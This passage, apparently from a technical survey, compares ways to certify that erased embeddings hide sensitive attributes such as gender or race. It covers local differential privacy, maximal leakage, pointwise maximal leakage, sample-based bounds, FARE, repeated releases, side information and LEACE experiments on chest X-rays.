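| Tweets (sentiment, race inferred from dialect) | 72.1% / 86.6% | 75.2% / 88.1% | 71.5% / 66.3% | 75.2% / 61.7% |
| Bias in Bios (profession, gender) | 79.3% / 75.9% | 79.0% / 69.5% | 77.9% / 62.2% | 77.8% / 56.9% |
| Celebrity photos (smiling, gender) | 85.7% / 81.3% | 85.3% / 87.0% | 85.1% / 59.0% | 84.8% / 65.5% |
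| Census (income, gender) | 83.4% / 78.2% | 83.1% / 78.2% | 82.9% / 68.1% | 82.3% / 70.3% |

Noise reduced what the new classifier could recover on all four datasets, at a cost of less than 1.5 percentage points of task accuracy. The adversary alone gave little or no protection except on the biographies. Adding it to the noise reduced leakage further for tweets and biographies but increased it slightly for photos and census records. The adversary did make the results fairer. On the tweets, the gap between the groups in how often the classifier recognised positive sentiment was 21 points with noise alone and under 2 with FEDERATE. (Both encoders trained against an adversary beat the unprotected one at predicting sentiment. Maheshwari and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in the data: the training tweets had a deliberately skewed mix of race and sentiment, while the test tweets were balanced.)

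The proof doesn't guarantee these low attribute accuracies. At ε = 8, the strongest setting tested, the proof allows a probe to identify a balanced binary attribute up to 99.97% of the time. The 56.9% accuracy for gender in the biographies is therefore a measurement with one type of classifier, like the LEACE probe results in the first section.

A better proof of LDP couldn't close this gap without reducing utility. Sentiment and race are both binary and balanced in the tweet test data, so a given ε sets the same accuracy limit for both. An encoder that supports 75.2% accuracy for sentiment can't satisfy LDP with ε below 1.1, and any ε at or above that value allows at least 75.2% for race. A certificate closer to the measured 61.7% would have to set a different limit for race than for sentiment, and would therefore depend on how each relates to the text.

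## Can these measures be checked from samples?

In practice, setting a limit on leakage about a single concept, such as race or gender, requires labeled data. Samples easily give lower bounds on leakage, since every successful probe provides one. Upper bounds are harder to get, and for an ordinary embedding they are impossible without further assumptions.

Suppose the erased embedding Z can take a trillion equally likely values. In the first case, women's and men's biographies both use all of them, so Z reveals nothing about gender. In the second, a random half of the values occur only for women and the rest only for men, so Z determines gender completely. A designer who draws 10,000 embeddings from each group will almost certainly see 20,000 different vectors in either case, and can't tell from them which case holds. Any method that certifies that the leak is small in the first case will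 therefore also do so in the second, where the certificate is false.

Real embeddings behave like this, because two biographies rarely have exactly the same vector. Certifying erasure from samples therefore requires either an assumption about the distribution, such as smoothness, or an eraser with few enough distinct outputs that each one recurs many times.

### How many samples does maximal leakage need?

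Issa and colleagues worked out how the required number of samples grows. Let N be the number of possible outputs and θ the probability of the rarest value of the secret. Estimating maximal leakage to a fixed accuracy takes at least on the order of N/(θ ln N) samples. For a concept with k values, a small error of d nats and a failure probability of β, they prove that about

16 × (N ln k + ln(5/β)) / (θ d²)

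samples are enough. For a balanced binary concept, an error of 0.02 nats and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 2.1 million samples if there are 32 outputs and 55 billion if there are a million. If one of the two values is an illness that affects 1% of people, even 32 outputs require 107 million.

The proof of the lower bound uses a case in which the leak is hard to see. All common values of the secret produce the N outputs with equal probability, while one rare value produces only s of them. If the rare value also produces each of its outputs with probability at least 1/N, then

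e^L = 2 − s/N.

Estimating the leakage L requires estimating s, which includes outputs that the rare value can produce but hasn't produced yet. That takes on the order of N/ln N observations of the rare value, which appears on average only once in 1/θ samples.

If nobody knows a lower limit on θ, no number of samples is enough. Suppose an eraser outputs a blank for everyone except one group of authors, whom it always identifies, and only one text in a trillion comes from that group. Maximal leakage doesn't depend on how common a value is, so it equals ln 2 here. But a designer who has never seen a text from the group will estimate it as zero.

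This obstacle is minor for gender, because the designer can collect equal numbers of women's and men's biographies, which makes θ one half. It is serious for authorship, because every author needs enough samples. It is worst for the representation channel, where the secret is the text itself and most texts occur at most once, so the designer should calculate the leakage from the eraser's probabilities. Issa and colleagues draw a similar lesson for computer hardware, that a memory controller engineers can analyse is preferable to one with complicated rules that they only believe to be secure.

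They also observe that most of the required samples protect against *overestimating* the leakage. This observation matters more for certificates than the main theorem does. Guarding only against underestimates requires a number of samples that doesn't depend on N, about 420,000 in the binary example. The formula for maximal leakage adds up the largest probability for each output, and random fluctuations tend to make the largest of several estimates too large. The estimated leakage is therefore usually too high, which is safe for a certificate, but it may be so high that it is useless.

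### Differential privacy from a black box

A company might send its texts to an outside service that returns erased embeddings and claims to satisfy local differential privacy (LDP) with a certain ε. The company can't inspect the eraser, but it can submit any text as often as it likes. *On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy* (Gorla, Jalouzot and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a company in this position can work out ε.

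Without assumptions about the output distributions, these measures cannot be checked from samples, even for a mechanism with only two inputs and two possible outputs. Gorla and colleagues prove that for any estimator, margin of error and confidence level above zero, there is a mechanism for which the estimate misses by more than the margin with a probability greater than the confidence level allows. This holds even if the number of samples is unlimited and the estimator uses the samples so far to decide when to stop, as long as it eventually stops.

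ε is hard to estimate from samples because a very rare output can determine it. For example, an eraser might return a mark with probability 10⁻¹² for one text and 10⁻¹⁵ for another, and otherwise a blank. Its ε would be at least ln 1000 ≈ 6.9, but if the two probabilities were equal, these texts would give an ε of zero. An estimator has to stop sampling at some point even if every output has been blank, and the mark can be so rare that it almost never appears before then. The estimate is then practically the same whatever the ratio of the two probabilities, so it can't be close to the true ε for every ratio.

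The same theorem covers central differential privacy, because the two inputs could be databases that differ in one entry. It also covers the concept channel, because the proof uses only samples from two distributions, which could be the embeddings of women's and men's biographies.

Gorla and colleagues show that estimation becomes possible under either of two conditions. One is that there are finitely many outputs and the estimator knows a positive lower limit on their probabilities. The other is that the output is a number in a closed interval and its density changes slowly enough. If the interval has width W and the density changes by at most K per unit of distance, then the density is never below

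1/W − KW/2,

which is positive when K < 2/W². Smoothness thus supplies the same kind of floor. The estimator divides the interval into bins, counts the samples from each input and returns the log of the largest ratio.

The smoothness condition is quite restrictive. Gorla and colleagues tested Laplace noise that is cut off at the ends of an interval of width 1. The condition held at ε = 1 but failed at ε = 1.25, so the theorem covers only fairly noisy mechanisms. But the estimator worked with about 1/400 of the samples the theorem requires.

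A customer also has to trust the vendor's claim that the distribution is smooth. If the estimate contradicts the claimed ε, the vendor was wrong about either the privacy or the smoothness, but an estimate that agrees with the claim might still be wrong because the distribution isn't smooth. Gorla and colleagues suggest checking whether neighbouring bins have similar counts, which can reveal that the distribution isn't smooth but can't confirm that it is.

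### Why audits give lower bounds

An audit of differential privacy runs a mechanism repeatedly and looks for evidence that ε is larger than claimed. The result is a lower bound for two reasons. *Lower Bounds for Rényi Differential Privacy in a Black-Box Setting* (Kutta, Askin and Dunsche, 2022) explains them for Rényi differential privacy, a relaxed form that limits a weighted average of the ratio between two output densities instead of its maximum.

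The true privacy parameter is the largest value over all pairs of inputs that the definition compares. An auditor can test only some pairs, and an untested pair might be worse. The auditor also has only a finite sample for each tested pair. From each sample, Kutta and colleagues compute a lower bound on the pair's true value that holds with, say, 95% confidence when samples are large, and they take the highest of these bounds. The guaranteed confidence in the result falls with each extra pair. For 20 independent pairs at 95% each, it is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. An auditor who wants 95% overall would need about 99.7% for each pair.

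A probe can serve as an audit, and it has the same limitation. If a classifier can tell the outputs for two texts apart with 90% balanced accuracy, then ε is at least ln 9 ≈ 2.2. If the classifier fails to do so, ε could still be larger than that.

The ratio of two estimated densities becomes unstable where the denominator is close to zero, so researchers replace very small denominators with a fixed minimum. This stabilises the estimate but also lowers it. That is acceptable in an audit, because a lower bound that is slightly too low is still valid, but a certificate based on this estimate would miss the rare outputs that matter most.

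### From a sample to the population

The negative results leave room for measures that average over outputs, provided there are few enough possible values to count. Suppose a random variable has N possible values, and compare the share of each in n samples with its true probability. Weissman and colleagues proved that, with confidence 1 − β, the absolute differences add up to at most

√( (2/n) × (ln(2ᴺ − 2) − ln β) ).

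This sum is called the L1 distance and is twice the total variation distance (TV).

Diaz, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *On the Robustness of Information-Theoretic Privacy Measures and Mechanisms*, used this bound to study a designer who fits an eraser to the frequencies in a sample and then applies it to new data. The adversary is stronger than the designer and knows the true distribution. If C has k values and X has M, the chance of guessing C correctly from Z differs between the sample and the population by at most

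√( (2/n) × (kM − ln β) ).

The bound holds for every eraser at once, because passing two distributions through the same eraser can't move them further apart. It therefore remains valid even if the eraser is a neural network trained on the same samples. However, M counts the possible values of the original representation, which makes the bound useless for text embeddings. A designer who fixes the eraser before drawing the samples can instead apply the theorem to Z and replace M with the number of possible outputs.

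For maximal leakage, Diaz and colleagues multiply the error bound for the chance of a correct guess by 2 divided by the smallest group's share of the sample. This factor is 4 for two equal groups and 200 if one group makes up 1%, so rare values are a problem here too. With 32 outputs and 20,000 samples from two equal groups, the possible error is 0.082 for the chance of a correct guess and 0.33 nats for maximal leakage, which is almost half of the highest leakage possible, 0.69 nats.

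The method of Diaz and colleagues does not cover mutual information. The method requires that a small change in the distribution cause at most a proportional change in the measure, but mutual information depends on the function p ln p, which becomes infinitely steep as p approaches zero. They cite earlier work with a slightly worse rate for mutual information, where the error shrinks like ln(n)/√n instead of 1/√n.

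Grosse, Saeidian and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Mechanism Design based on Empirical Distributions*, carried this approach over to pointwise maximal leakage (PML). They assume that the designer knows the mechanism exactly, that the secret has finitely many values and that the only unknown is how common each value is. Suppose the mechanism satisfies ε-PML for the estimated distribution, and the true distribution is within an L1 distance of b. Then it satisfies ε′-PML for the true one, with

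ε′ = ε − ln(1 − b e^ε / 2).

PML compares P(z|x) with the overall probability of z. Replacing the estimated input distribution with the true one moves at most b/2 of the probability between inputs, so it can lower the probability of z by at most b/2 times the largest P(z|x). This largest P(z|x) is at most e^ε times the estimated probability of z, so the true probability of z is at least (1 − b e^ε/2) times the estimated one.

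For a secret with 20 equally common values, 10,000 samples and a failure probability of one in 100,000, b is 0.071. A mechanism designed for ε = 0.5 then satisfies PML with ε′ = 0.56, so uncertainty about the distribution weakens the guarantee only slightly. Grosse and colleagues also derived the best mechanism for a binary secret when the distribution lies within a given distance of the estimate. As that distance grows to include every possible distribution, the mechanism becomes randomised response, the standard mechanism for LDP. With more data, a designer can therefore move gradually from the strict guarantee of LDP to the milder one of PML, which increased utility considerably in their numerical examples.

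Here, the failure probability is the chance that the whole sample was misleading, in which case the limit could fail for every output. In the earlier Gaussian example, a small δ meant that a few outputs in a million revealed more than the limit.

The theorem removes the need to know how common each value of the concept is, but in concept erasure designers usually know roughly how many biographies are women's. They don't know the concept channel P(z|c), which the theorem takes as given. The theorem does apply if the secret is the text itself, because the designer knows the eraser. A bound on what Z reveals about the text also limits what it reveals about gender. But the secret then has as many values as there are possible texts, so the designer would first have to sort the texts into a small number of types.

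### Encoders with finitely many cells

Sorting inputs into a few types also helps with erasure itself. In *10 Years of Fair Representations*, Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) argue that a deterministic network with one-to-one activation functions can't remove any information about a sensitive attribute, because different inputs always receive different representations. Their theorem is too broad as stated, because the weights must also keep inputs distinct, and a layer whose weights are all zero maps every input to one point. But trained weights rarely map two records in a dataset to exactly the same vector, so the practical concern remains. They also used automated machine learning to look for sensitive information in the output of eight methods on six datasets, and concluded that deterministic methods without rounding have serious problems removing it. The theorem doesn't cover random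 encoders, low-precision outputs or encoders that assign each input to a cluster.

The last option is the basis of FARE, which Jovanović and colleagues built to meet their own standard for a practical certificate. FARE trains a decision tree, which sorts records with a series of yes-or-no questions about their features. All records that reach the same leaf, or cell, receive the same representation. Training normally selects questions that separate the task labels. FARE also favors questions that leave the sensitive groups evenly mixed in each cell, and a parameter sets the balance between the two goals.

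With finitely many cells, the best possible probe is no longer mysterious. It looks up which group is more likely to produce each cell, and its balanced accuracy is

Σ P(z) × max{ P(C=0|z) / (2P(C=0)), P(C=1|z) / (2P(C=1)) },

with the sum over cells. FARE bounds each part of this expression from data. It estimates the overall group shares from the training set, which is legitimate because they don't depend on the encoder. It then uses a separate validation set to compute an upper confidence limit for each group's share in every cell. Finally, it averages the resulting limits over a test set and adds a margin for sampling error. The three steps share a total failure probability of 5%. Doubling the resulting accuracy and subtracting 1 gives a limit on the TV between the groups, and therefore on the gap between the rates at which any classifier can select them.

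On a dataset of health records with age as the sensitive attribute, one classifier that used FARE's cells was 79.3% accurate at its task and had a selection gap of 26.2 percentage points. The certificate guaranteed that no classifier could have a gap above 39.1 points, so no probe could predict the age group with more than 69.6% balanced accuracy. Jovanović and colleagues then trained 24 other classifiers on the same cells, half of them to be as unfair as possible. Some had larger gaps than the first, but all stayed below the certified limit.

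FARE reduced accuracy moderately. Its most accurate setting was at most 1.5 percentage points below a classifier trained on the original data. FARE performed less well on five health tasks that its encoder wasn't trained for. In one of them, the classifier's gap was at most 20 points, but the certified bound was 73. Much of that difference may be real leakage that this classifier didn't use, since the certificate has to cover every classifier. Where the certified bound was as low as 12 points, accuracy was between 63.0% and 69.5%.

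These experiments used tables with a modest number of features. Text embeddings would need another way to form cells, such as clustering. The certification procedure accepts any encoder with finitely many outputs, and Jovanović and colleagues tried k-means clustering. They warn, however, that clusters chosen without regard to fairness are likely to give a poor trade-off. The certificate also covers only the population the samples came from, so a certificate computed on collection B from the first section could be badly wrong for collection A.

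### A worked example with 32 cells

The numbers in this example are calculated, not taken from an experiment. Suppose a designer fixes an encoder with 32 cells before drawing 10,000 biographies of women and 10,000 of men. The measured TV is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two groups' observed shares in each cell.

Allow a failure probability of 2.5% for each group, or 5% in total. With N = 32 and n = 10,000, Weissman and colleagues' bound limits the L1 error to 0.072 in each group. This corresponds to a TV of 0.036 for each, so with 95% confidence

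true TV ≤ measured TV + 0.072.

The possible error of 0.072 in total variation (TV) adds 3.6 percentage points to the best balanced accuracy. With a million cells, the same formula would add 11.8 to the TV, so the bound would be uninformative, since TV can't exceed 1. Reducing the error term to 0.072 again would take about 268 million samples from each group.

But a certificate only has to avoid being too low, and as Issa and colleagues observed for maximal leakage, that is much easier. Chance differences between two samples tend to raise the measured TV, so its average over many repetitions is never below the true TV. Replacing a single biography changes it by at most 1/n. A standard result for quantities with this property, McDiarmid's inequality, then gives with confidence 1 − β

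true TV ≤ measured TV + √( ln(1/β) / n ).

The added term is now 0.017, or 0.9 points of balanced accuracy. FARE's separate confidence limits for each cell would add roughly 0.13 if all 20,000 biographies were used to compute them and were spread evenly across the cells.

For a binary concept, maximal leakage is ln(1 + TV), and for balanced groups mutual information is at most TV × ln 2, so the result converts directly. If the measured TV is 0.05, the two bounds certify the following:

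| | L1 bound | One-sided bound |
|---|---|---|
| TV | at most 0.122 | at most 0.067 |
| Best balanced accuracy | at most 56.1% | at most 53.4% |
| Maximal leakage | at most 0.115 nats | at most 0.065 nats |
| Mutual information (balanced groups) | at most 0.085 nats | at most 0.047 nats |

This is a true upper bound on mutual information from samples, and it assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. By the same argument, for a concept with k values and n samples of each, e^L is at most the sum of the largest observed shares plus √(k ln(1/β)/(2n)). For five race categories with 10,000 samples each, the extra term is 0.027, which raises the bound on the best balanced accuracy by about half a percentage point.

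The number of cells affects the one-sided formula only through the measured TV. Suppose the two groups have the same distribution. If it is spread evenly over 32 cells, chance alone produces a measured TV of about 0.03. If it is spread evenly over a million cells, the two samples have only about 100 cells in common and the measured TV is about 0.99, so the certificate is correct but useless. With real-valued embeddings, where every text has its own vector, the measured TV is 1.

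The confidence level also holds only if the designer tests a single encoder. Someone who tries 20 encoders on the same samples and keeps the one with the best certificate should allow each a failure probability of 0.25%, which raises the added term only from 0.017 to 0.024.

### Why nearly empty cells rule out bounds on ratios

The same data may give no bound on LDP or local information privacy (LIP). Suppose that five of the 10,000 women's biographies and none of the 10,000 men's fall into a certain cell. The cell adds only 0.00025 to the measured TV, but LDP limits the ratio between the cell's probabilities for women and for men. With no men in 10,000 draws, the probability for men could be anything from zero to about 0.0003. Since it could be zero, the ratio has no upper limit and no finite ε can be certified. LIP has no certain bound either, because the probability of "man" given this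 cell could also be zero. PML can't exceed 0.69 for a balanced binary concept, but this one cell prevents the designer from certifying anything lower.

Merging sparse cells with fuller ones helps, as long as the designer chooses the mergers before looking at the certification sample. If each of the 32 cells contains about 312 biographies from each group, simultaneous 95% confidence limits for all 64 probabilities certify LDP for the concept channel with only ε ≈ 0.38, even when the observed counts match exactly. That ε allows a probe a balanced accuracy of 59%, while the one-sided TV bound for the same counts allows only 50.9%. Anyone who needs a limit for each output therefore gets a looser limit on probes, unless they use both certificates.

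A little noise can also provide the minimum probability that Gorla and colleagues require. Suppose the encoder replaces the true cell with a random one in 10% of cases. This guarantees every cell a probability of at least 0.0031 in both groups. If a cell contains 31 biographies from each group, the data limit the numerator of the ratio to about 0.0053, and the noise keeps the denominator at 0.0031 or more. The ratio is therefore at most about 1.7, so ε for that cell is at most about 0.53. From the noise mechanism alone, the designer could prove only that ε is at most 5.7.

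## Does a guarantee survive further processing, repeated releases and outside knowledge?

A certificate describes one erased representation in isolation. In practice, later layers transform that representation, a publisher may release many texts by the same author, and recipients already know things about the people concerned.

### Further processing

Let W be anything that later layers compute from Z, with or without extra randomness. The factor by which seeing W changes the probability of a concept value is

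r(c,w) = Σ P(z|w) r(c,z), summed over z.

This is a weighted average of the factors for Z, so it lies between the smallest and the largest of them. A limit on PML or LIP for all outputs of Z therefore also holds for W. An LDP guarantee holds for W too, because P(w|c) and P(w|c′) average P(z|c) and P(z|c′) with the same weights. The data processing inequality ensures that total variation, mutual information and maximal leakage don't increase.

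Linear guardedness has no such protection. In the earlier example, every man's erased embedding is 0 and a woman's is +1 or −1, so both means are 0. A single ReLU unit, which replaces negative numbers with 0, raises the women's mean to ½ and leaves the men's at 0. Two such units can compute the absolute value, and a linear classifier can then separate the men from the women perfectly. Since neural networks consist largely of steps like this, equal means at one layer guarantee little about the means at the next.

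The averaging argument also requires that W depend on C only through Z. A language model keeps one vector per token, and its attention layers copy information between tokens. If the designer erases gender only from the last token's vector, later layers can copy it back from the others. Z can even be a constant while W is a copy of an unerased vector, so a perfect certificate for Z doesn't limit how much W reveals about C. The designer has to erase gender from every vector that later layers can read, and the certificate has to cover all of those vectors jointly.

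### When a failure probability doesn't survive

The version of PML that allows failures requires PML(z) ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ. *Information Leakage Envelopes* (Saeidian, Pinzón and Palamidessi, 2026) gives an example that breaks this guarantee. The secret has four equally likely values, and the rows show the probabilities of four outputs.

| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 |
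|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Value 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Value 3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Value 4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| PML | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.105 | 0.105 |

Outputs 1 and 2 identify the value with certainty, but together they occur only 10% of the time. The mechanism therefore satisfies PML with ε = 0.105 and δ = 0.1. Merging output 1 with output 3, and output 2 with output 4, produces two outputs that each occur half the time and have a PML of ln 1.2 ≈ 0.18. Both exceed the old limit of 0.105, so the failure probability rises from 10% to 100%.

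The merger reveals nothing new, and maximal leakage falls from ln 1.4 to ln 1.2. The guarantee can still fail because it counts the outputs above a threshold, and mixing a very revealing output with a harmless one can produce a larger number of moderately revealing ones. A company that certifies Z this way but ships W therefore can't pass the certificate on to its customers.

The paper that introduced PML in 2022 offered a repair called event maximal leakage. It ignores single outputs and looks at events, meaning sets of outputs, that have a probability of at least δ:

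max ln [ P(Z in A | c) / P(Z in A) ], over all values c and all events A with P(Z in A) ≥ δ.

To cover randomised processing, an event may include an output with some probability. The maximum equals the largest PML that any later output with probability δ or more can have, so processing can't increase it. It is also easy to compute, because one only has to sort the outputs by the factor r for each value and add them up until their total probability is δ. In the example with δ = 0.1, the largest factor is 2.44.

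Event maximal leakage can understate disclosure that is spread over many rare outputs, each with probability below δ. Suppose an eraser names the author of a text in 1% of cases, and there are a million equally likely authors. With δ = 0.01, event maximal leakage is only ln 2, even though the eraser fully identifies some authors, because an event with probability at least δ can at most double the probability of any one author.

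Saeidian and colleagues therefore define the PML envelope. For each δ, it is the smallest ε such that, after any later processing, the PML stays below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. A small set of bad outputs can no longer be ignored, because later processing can mix a tiny share of the good outputs into the bad ones, making the bad ones slightly more common and hardly less revealing. The envelope is ln 4 for every δ up to 0.1 in the four-value example, and 13.8 for every δ up to 0.01 in the example with a million authors. Both values mean complete disclosure.

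Computing the envelope is hard in general. Saeidian and colleagues prove that it is at most L + ln(1/δ), where L is the maximal leakage. The bound on the share of revealing outputs from the section on maximal leakage gives a tighter result, because L can't rise under processing:

envelope at δ ≤ ln( 1 + (e^L − 1)/δ ).

Rare disclosure reaches this limit. It satisfied the original guarantee with ε = 0 and δ = 0.01, but its envelope at that δ is 0.69, the maximum for gender. The envelope falls to 0.18 at δ = 0.05. For label flipping, the envelope is 0.11 at every δ because all outputs are equally revealing.

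(ε,δ)-LDP does survive processing, but Saeidian and colleagues point out that its δ is only a lower bound on the chance that the log-ratio of the two probabilities exceeds ε. People often mistake δ for that chance itself and call it a failure probability. Label flipping satisfies (ε,δ)-LDP with ε = 0 and δ = 0.118, yet the log-ratio is 0.24 whenever the label matches the person's gender, which happens 55.9% of the time.

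### A hundred releases about one author

Suppose that a publisher releases n erased representations of texts by the same author, and that they are independent of each other once we know the author's gender. Then the probabilities multiply:

P(z₁,…,zₙ|c) = P(z₁|c) × … × P(zₙ|c).

The ratios that LDP limits multiply across releases, so n releases that each satisfy ε-LDP together satisfy nε-LDP. The maximal leakage of several releases together is at most the sum of their individual leakages, because the largest product can't exceed the product of the largest factors. The same bound holds for mutual information, because whatever two releases both reveal counts only once.

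PML has no rule this simple. Suppose the concept has three equally likely values and each release names, at random, one of the two that are wrong. A single release leaves two candidates, so its PML is ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41. Half the time, two releases name different wrong values and leave only the right one. The PML is then ln 3 ≈ 1.10, more than twice 0.41. What does hold is

PML(z₁,z₂) ≤ PML(z₁) + PML(z₂ given z₁),

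where the last term starts from the observer's beliefs after seeing z₁. Those beliefs may make some value much rarer than it was, which leaves more room for its probability to rise. Maximal leakage stays within its rule here, with ln 1.5 for one release and exactly twice that for two.

In both running examples, an observer who sees a hundred releases can usually infer the author's gender. With rare disclosure, the chance that at least one release reveals it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63.4%, and guessing in the other cases brings the accuracy to 81.7%. With label flipping, a majority vote over the releases is right about 88% of the time.

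| | Rare disclosure | Label flipping |
|---|---|---|
| Best balanced accuracy, one release | 50.5% | 55.9% |
| Best balanced accuracy, 100 releases | 81.7% | 88% |
| Mutual information, 100 releases | 0.44 nats | 0.41 nats |
| Maximal leakage, 100 releases | 0.49 nats | 0.57 nats |
| Authors whose gender the observer knows with over 99% certainty | 63% | 23% |

The mutual information of the individual releases adds up to 0.69 nats for both mechanisms, which is the most that gender can contain, so the sum no longer rules out any amount of leakage. After a hundred releases, label flipping exposes almost a quarter of the authors, although the main argument for it was that it never exposes anyone.

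### Texts that depend on each other

Texts by one author are rarely independent given gender. They often repeat each other and so reveal less together than independent texts would, but they can also reveal far more. Suppose every author has two biographies, each equally likely to read like a nurse's or a surgeon's, whatever the author's gender. A woman's two biographies always read alike, and a man's always differ. Either biography's label, nurse or surgeon, is independent of gender on its own, so every measure of the concept channel is zero for each release, but the two labels together reveal gender with certainty.

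Certificates for the representation channel don't have this problem, as long as the eraser draws new noise for each text. The probability of all the outputs given all the texts is then the product of the probabilities for each text, even if the texts are related. If the eraser swaps the nurse or surgeon label a quarter of the time, it satisfies LDP with ε = ln 3. Two releases together satisfy it with ε = 2 ln 3, so an observer can guess gender with at most 90% accuracy. In the example with matching biographies, an observer who checks whether the two noisy labels agree is right 62.5% of the time.

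Adding up ε is wasteful when there are many releases. A hundred releases with ε = 0.02 satisfy LDP with ε = 2, which allows 88% accuracy for a balanced binary concept. But each release contains at most ε²/8 = 0.00005 nats about its text, so all hundred contain at most 0.005 nats, and Pinsker's inequality limits the accuracy to 55%. I find this the most practical use of mutual information in the whole comparison. It says little about single outputs, but for weak releases it keeps a much better account of the total than ε does. (If the same text comes up again, the designer should reuse the stored output, because a copy reveals nothing new.)

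For maximal leakage, *Bounds on Maximal Leakage over Bayesian Networks* improves on simple addition. Let Z₁ be the first release and X₂ the text behind the second, and let L₁ and L₂ be the leakages from C to Z₁ and from X₂ to Z₂. Then, under a technical condition that this eraser meets,

e^L ≤ e^(L₁+L₂) − (e^(L₂) − 1) × τ,

where τ is the sum, over all pairs (z₁,x₂), of the lowest probability that any value of C gives the pair. In collection A of the first section, with two biographies per person that are independent given gender, τ is 0.40. The limit on accuracy falls from 97.5% to 87.5%, although the true figure is 65%. The catch is that τ depends on how men's and women's texts are distributed, so a designer who has only the eraser can't compute it.

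### Outside knowledge

In the example with two biographies, the first label is outside knowledge that lets someone interpret the second. He et al. describe the simplest case. Let the task label Y and the concept C be independent fair coin tosses, and let Z be their exclusive-or, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. Z is independent of C, so erasure is perfect. But anyone who knows Y can work out C from Z.

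One eraser from the privacy funnel section does this. It merges the female nurse with the male surgeon, and the female surgeon with the male nurse, so an employer who receives its output along with the applicant's job title learns the applicant's gender. If the eraser instead merges people of the same profession, its output only repeats the job title.

Conditional maximal leakage detects the difference. Issa and colleagues define it with the same guessing game, except that the adversary has side information S both before and after seeing Z. Its formula is

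L(C→Z|S) = max over s of ln Σ max over c of P(z|c,s),

where the sum is over z and c ranges over the values that are still possible given s. For the exclusive-or eraser it is ln 2 when S is the profession, and for the sensible one it is zero. The maximum over s makes the measure strict. If Z reveals gender only for astronauts, the conditional leakage is still ln 2, however few astronauts there are.

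A designer can't list everything that recipients might know. Some certificates for the representation channel hold regardless, provided that the side information has no connection with the eraser's noise. Knowing S changes which texts are likely, but not what the eraser does with a text:

P(z|c,s) = Σ P(z|x) P(x|c,s), summed over x.

The LDP limit is the same for every s, as are the limits from the eraser's maximal leakage, its capacity and its largest TV between two inputs. The PML limit can change with s, because PML depends on how likely each text was to begin with.

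### Perfect erasure leaks to anyone who knows the task

Certificates for the concept channel run into a conflict that no better eraser can remove. Suppose task and concept are binary, and let π₁ and π₀ be the shares of the two groups with task label 1. If Z revealed nothing about C to someone who knows Y, its distribution would depend only on Y. Call it h₁ for label 1 and h₀ for label 0. The two groups would then differ by

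P(z|C=1) − P(z|C=0) = (π₁ − π₀) [ h₁(z) − h₀(z) ].

Perfect erasure requires this to be zero for every z. If the groups have different label frequencies, h₁ and h₀ must be equal, and Z is useless for the task. Therefore, as He and colleagues prove, a perfectly erased representation that carries any information about a task associated with the concept must leak the concept to anyone who knows the task label. The earlier conflict between global and task-conditional linear erasure is the same result for means.

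The leak can be large. In collection A, the best perfect eraser outputs "unclear" for three quarters of female nurses but for no male nurse. Someone who sees "unclear" and knows that the person is a nurse can therefore infer that she is a woman. Among nurses, the best balanced accuracy for predicting gender from the output is 87.5%.

He and colleagues measured this kind of leak for linear erasers in their chest X-ray study, using 19,237 images from a hospital in New Zealand. The task label was a collapsed lung, and the concept was a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. The two are closely related, since 88% of images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. Conditional LEACE is their variant of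 LEACE.

| | Original | LEACE | Conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, attacker sees only the embedding | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

The diagnosis alone predicts the tube with a score of 0.886. An auditor who compares this with the 0.804 in the first row would wrongly conclude that the LEACE embeddings reveal nothing beyond the diagnosis, as the second row shows. LEACE also made treated collapsed lungs harder for a linear classifier to detect than untreated ones, whereas they were easier to detect before erasure.

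For each of the two diagnoses, conditional LEACE finds the direction that separates images with a tube from images without one, then projects out both directions. The result is one fixed map that can be applied to a new image without knowing its diagnosis. It recovered 76% of the linear accuracy that LEACE had lost. It appears worse at erasure in the first row only because it keeps what the diagnosis already reveals about the tube.

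Neither eraser comes close to hiding the tube from a neural network. Conditional LEACE also had to estimate one of its directions in 768 dimensions from about 100 images with a tube but no collapsed lung. On new images, a linear attacker who knew the diagnosis scored 0.624 after conditional LEACE and 0.606 after LEACE. An older method, which uses each image's tube label to subtract the overall difference between the groups, raised a neural attacker's score within diagnoses by 0.07 to 0.14 compared with no erasure.

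To see how general this is, He and colleagues repeated the test on 85 pairs of attributes from the celebrity photos in CelebA, with four image models. After LEACE, an attacker who knew the task label scored between 0.86 and 0.90 on average, and at least 91% of the original leakage within labels remained. The conflict between the two kinds of erasure explains little of the remaining leakage, because most of the pairs were only weakly associated and linear attackers did far worse (0.58 for one of the models). Most of what remained was nonlinear information, which LEACE isn't designed to remove. Conditional LEACE helped mainly in the third of pairs with the strongest association, where it avoided about two thirds of the linear loss that came from comparing people with different values of the concept. Over all 85 pairs, that reduction in loss wasn't statistically significant after correction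 for multiple tests.
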